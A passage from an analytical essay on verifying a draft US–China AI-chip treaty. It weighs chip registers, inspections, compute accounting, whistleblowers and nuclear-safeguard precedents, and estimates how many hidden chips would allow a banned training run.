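where p is the chance they want of catching a violation and m is the share of entries that are false. Suppose a state lists 2.2 million chips but has moved 220,000 of them to a secret site. Inspectors who check just 22 randomly chosen chips have a 90% chance of asking for at least one that isn't there. But if the state never listed those 220,000 chips, inspectors could check every entry on the list and find nothing wrong.

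Baker also describes ways to catch undeclared chips at declared sites. Inspectors would count the chips in the server rooms and read the serial numbers of some they chose themselves. They would compare the building with its floor plans to find hidden rooms, and watch the exits so that nobody could remove chips before inspectors reached them. An operator who can't produce a chip might claim to have shipped it the day before. Baker would prevent this by requiring sites to hold each chip for a minimum time between receiving and shipping it. These checks would not detect chips in buildings that inspectors don't know about.

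Checks on how the chips are used depend on the chip count too. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, an operator keeps a log of its work, and inspectors confirm as much of it as they can. They then calculate

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours of confirmed work.

A site passes if the chip-hours that inspectors have not confirmed are too few for a banned training run. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors confirm 6.9 million, the remaining 300,000 are far too few for a run like DeepSeek-V3's, which took about 2.8 million. But 4,000 uncounted chips at the site would add 2.88 million chip-hours, enough for the whole run, and the log would still show no problem.

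Inspectors could confirm part of the log by repeating some of the declared work and comparing the results. This might expose false figures that are consistent with each other. Repeating the work would require a computing centre that both governments trusted not to leak the developer's code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A developer might also prepare code and data so that the repeated part looks right, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an unsolved problem.

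Power meters would help inspectors estimate the chips' total work, and network taps would let them compare the data passing between chips with the declared work. A cruder method, which may be ready sooner, is to limit the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does, so each group could still serve users, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. The method does not depend on the operator describing the work honestly, but inspectors could install the limits only on chips they had found.

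Whistleblowers and spies are the main way to learn about the rest. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but say their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A government could also stop its employees from contacting anyone abroad. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews as a remedy, and the draft treaty would offer asylum to informants and their families. Even so, a Chinese engineer would be taking a great risk. The economist Gao Shanwen dropped out of public view for most of a year after only questioning the growth rate.

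### Why the first declaration is the hardest

Once inspectors have an accurate list, they can keep it up to date by tracking changes:

chips now = chips first declared + made + imported − exported − destroyed.

Inspectors can watch the events that every term after the first describes. Under the draft treaty, monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and a state would announce any transfer 14 days in advance. The first term covers everything that happened before inspectors arrived. If it is 220,000 too low, every later total will be too low by the same amount, however carefully inspectors record the changes. GDP figures carry old omissions forward in the same way.

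Scher and colleagues propose checking the first declaration against several years of sales records from chip makers, server builders and distributors. This should work fairly well for legally imported chips, because Nvidia and its Taiwanese manufacturer keep their records outside mainland China. But by ChinaTalk's count, about half the AI computing power inside China comes from chips made there. Companies such as Huawei hold the records of those sales, and the government making the declaration has a good deal of influence over these companies.

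Smuggled chips disappear from the supplier's records when someone diverts them. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. That range is so wide that comparing reported data with outside estimates couldn't reveal an omission of 220,000 chips.

Records can also be lost without any intent to deceive. A start-up may have bought chips in 2021, resold some, thrown others away and gone bankrupt. Its government could truthfully say that it doesn't know where the chips are, but a dishonest government could give the same answer. Under the draft treaty, a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. A similar rule would have dealt with China's coal mines that closed only on paper, but the treaty's rule can't establish what happened to chips that owners say they scrapped before the treaty began.

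The treaty's timetable shows that its drafters expect small clusters to be hard to find. Authorities would start monitoring sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those with more than 1,000 by day 10 and those with more than 100 by day 100. They would then need up to two years to find clusters of 16 to 100. The register is due on day 120, so it would probably be incomplete even if the state filed it in good faith.

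Nuclear inspectors have also had to check initial declarations. In the early 1990s, North Korea accepted full IAEA safeguards and declared its nuclear material. According to Baker, the first inspections found that the country had processed more plutonium than it claimed. Diplomats then tried and failed to keep North Korea from getting the bomb. The inspections had worked, but detecting a discrepancy in past production doesn't reveal where the missing material is or make anyone hand it over.

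South Africa is a more hopeful case. It acquired nuclear weapons in secret, and Baker counts it among several countries that revealed hidden programmes after their leaders or incentives changed. A government that wants to be believed can open its archives and let its former staff talk. Inspectors would find it much harder to confirm that a government had declared all of an old stock if it only answered their questions.

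Processing nuclear material also leaves evidence behind, an advantage that chips lack. If the waste from a plant contains less plutonium than it should, someone may have taken the missing plutonium to a secret facility.

Despite this advantage, the IAEA often can't determine whether a country has declared everything. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries under its strongest safeguards had undeclared material or activities. It has also relied heavily on outside information to find undeclared sites. Baker found four countries where it investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three, the investigation began mainly or entirely with tips from intelligence agencies. In the fourth, Iraq, the UN Security Council had given inspectors unusual powers after the Gulf War.

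An incomplete chip register may do less lasting harm than an incomplete plutonium declaration, because AI chips typically stay useful for only a few years. Some people argue that governments needn't hunt for old chips, since new ones will soon far outnumber them. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. Better methods could also make the hidden chips more useful. The computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, 220,000 hidden chips could do what takes almost 2 million today. This is one reason the draft treaty restricts research as well as chips.

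### What a small omission would allow

Suppose a state declares 2.2 million H100-equivalents, which is about China's official total for June 2026, and leaves out a further 10%. If the 220,000 hidden chips run at 35% of their peak speed for 100 days, they can perform

220,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 6.6 × 10^26 operations.

This is 660 times the limit in the draft treaty and about 200 times what DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took. The chips would pass the limit in less than four hours. The table repeats this calculation for other omissions, using error sizes from China's official statistics where there is a natural comparison.

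| Chips omitted, as a share of those declared | Number of chips | Operations in 100 days | Multiple of the 10^24 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015% | 334 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 |
| 0.47% (stated error rate of the last economic census) | 10,340 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 31 |
| 3% (roughly a census revision of GDP) | 66,000 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 200 |
| 10% | 220,000 | 6.6 × 10^26 | 660 |
| 17% (the 2015 revision of coal use for 2012) | 374,000 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 1,100 |

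To rule out a single banned run, the register would have to be accurate to about one chip in 6,600. No national statistic, in China or anywhere else, could be expected to be that accurate. Under the draft treaty's even stricter assumption that chips would train in an 8-bit format at 50% of peak speed, 117 chips would be enough for a banned run.

A higher limit would allow for more error. If negotiators chose 10^26 operations, a state would need to hide about 33,000 chips, or 1.5% of its declared stock, to exceed the limit in 100 days. Baker assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. By that standard, a 3% omission could matter and a 10% omission would.

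The larger figures assume that the state can link all its hidden chips for one training run. In a single building, 220,000 H100s would need about 300 megawatts with cooling, and someone would almost certainly notice. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be hard to find. The state would need more than 22 sites to keep each one under 10,000 chips, and more than 220 to keep each one under 1,000.

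Chips at scattered sites exchange data slowly, so they would spend more time idle. Even if this cut their efficiency to a tenth of the assumed level, the 220,000 chips would still exceed the draft treaty's limit by a factor of 66. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at distributed training, and that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could eventually carry out a large run together. Linking sites hardly matters for the smallest violation in the table, because its 334 chips would fit in one building and draw less than half a megawatt.

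### Which faults the measures would catch

Many of the faults in Chinese statistics would be easy to prevent or detect under a chip agreement. The ratings in the table below are rough judgements and assume that the state grants the access it has promised.

| Fault in Chinese data | Best measure under a chip agreement | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| Forms that don't specify a number format | Counts by chip model, converted at fixed rates | High |
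| County officials dictating firms' returns | Inspectors counting chips on site | High at declared sites |
| Mines that closed only on paper | Inspectors watching the destruction of chips | High for listed chips |
| Verifiers who signed without checking | Inspectors from the rival state | High |
| A definition that changed midway | Changes only with both sides' approval | High |
| Series that stopped appearing | Fixed reporting dates | High |
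| False coal samples, cotton in air monitors | Re-running work, sealed sensors and cameras | Moderate, once the technology exists |
| Small mines missing from the register | Supplier records and whistleblowers | Low for small clusters |
| Smuggled chips that owners don't report | Informants on the black market | Low |
| A site that the central government hides | Spies, satellites and whistleblowers | High for large sites, low for small ones |

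Definitions are the easiest thing for negotiators to fix. The draft treaty defines an H100-equivalent as 989 TFLOPS in FP16, without the doubled "sparse" rating. For training runs, it counts the higher of the FP16 equivalent and the operations in the format the developer used, so a state could not lower a run's compute count by choosing a different format.

Rival inspectors would also want to find violations, such as an extra server room, whereas the verifiers in China's carbon market had no such motive. The draft treaty requires American and Chinese inspectors to be on site and approve any run above 10^22 operations. These inspectors might exaggerate what they find or spy, but they are unlikely to sign a report without inspecting the site.

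Tampering at the point of measurement, as with the cotton yarn in Xi'an's air monitors, is harder to prevent. The operator of a data centre could feed a false signal to a power meter or network tap even if the device itself worked perfectly. Scher and colleagues propose combining the devices with cameras and inspectors who stay on site. These measures would have prevented the tampering in Xi'an, but they may not stop a government's best engineers.

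None of the measures deals well with chips that were already missing from the records when the agreement began, especially if their owners keep them in small clusters. The worst case is a chip that a Chinese factory made before monitoring started and the central government then hid. No foreign supplier has a record of it, it never crossed a border, and the officials who would normally catch a dishonest company are the ones hiding it. A few hundred such chips would exceed the draft treaty's limit, and satellites would not detect them.

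An inspector with a good tip might still find undeclared sites, but the draft treaty makes this unnecessarily hard. Visits to suspected sites require a consensus of its Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, 30 of the 51 council members can approve an inspection, so no single member can block one. Other states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as Baker and colleagues point out, but a veto would still keep them from learning what was in the building.

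The draft treaty also allows only 20 such inspections a year in each country unless the council changes the number. If a state spread 220,000 chips over 220 sites, inspectors would need 11 years to visit them all, even if they knew every address.

### Whether declarations are worth having

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues begins with a compulsory register, even though they doubt the value of voluntary reporting. They predict that China and the United States will each assume the other is hiding chips, so a list alone would reassure nobody.

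The best reason to require a declaration from an untrusted government is that others can then try to disprove it. Syria once told the IAEA that it had bought some suspicious material to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Iran said a particular site had been inactive during a certain period, but commercial satellite images indicated otherwise. Neither statement was reliable, but both were useful because they were specific enough to check.

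A register also reduces what inspectors have to prove. If they discover an unlisted data centre with 5,000 AI chips, the omission is itself a violation, and they don't have to work out what the chips were doing. Without a register, the government could say it had never been asked to declare the building.

Another view is that governments would not need declarations if they tracked chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies can make the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. If every new chip also reported its location, a state's declaration would add little.

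That may work for future chips, but existing ones have no such feature, and their owners could refuse to install it. Anyone who extracted the secret key a chip uses to identify itself could also fake its location. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop, and they had seen no significant progress more than a year later. They are hopeful that, once secure versions exist, engineers could add them to existing chips within one or two years, but only if inspectors already know where the chips are. In China, the state that makes the declaration also controls the factories, so monitoring them requires its cooperation, as inspecting data centres does.

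The most sensible of these positions for now is therefore to treat the declaration as a claim to be tested. Tracking chips at the source will become a better substitute as old chips wear out.

### The same tests for the United States

The United States would also have to submit a register, and China would have reason to doubt it. The same percentage error would hide far more chips in the US register than in the Chinese one. If the United States has 10 to 15 million H100-equivalents, as estimates cited by the South China Morning Post suggest, omitting 10% would hide 1 to 1.5 million. In 100 days, those chips could perform 3 to 4.5 × 10^27 operations, five to seven times as many as the hidden chips in the Chinese example.

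There is no official American total to compare with the register. Outsiders could use company accounts and satellite images instead, but the most detailed sales records belong to Nvidia, an American company. Chinese officials might trust those records as little as American officials would trust Huawei's. Verification features built into the chips would raise the same problem. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with this approach, and China could reasonably fear that an American chip would share its location with the US government as well as with inspectors.

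American whistleblowers may have better prospects. Wasil and colleagues describe how the US securities regulator awarded $83 million to three people who had exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. But the law behind that award covers securities, and Baker and colleagues cite reports that AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers.

Both countries could also exploit the draft treaty's exception for sites that are sensitive for national security, where either government would be most likely to run a forbidden project. The treaty lets inspectors use less intrusive methods at these sites because armed forces and intelligence agencies would otherwise refuse to take part.

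### Disclosures before a treaty

Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Baker and colleagues described lawmakers in both countries retreating from stricter AI rules around then, for fear of falling behind the other country. Scher and colleagues therefore propose building up to a halt in stages. In an early stage, countries would voluntarily disclose how many data centres and models they have above agreed sizes.

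Nobody would verify these early figures, but they could still be valuable. A state gains little by hiding chips before any limit exists, although it might hide them for military reasons or exaggerate to look strong. Once a limit was under discussion, others could compare the register with what the state had said earlier.

China's published totals for computing power could also be used to check its declarations under a treaty. If the government reported about 2.2 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and later declared only 1.5 million, other countries would ask what had happened to the rest. China could answer, perhaps correctly, that the old figure used sparse ratings or counted some chips twice. Inspectors would need the site-by-site returns behind the 2026 total to check this, but Chinese law keeps those returns confidential.
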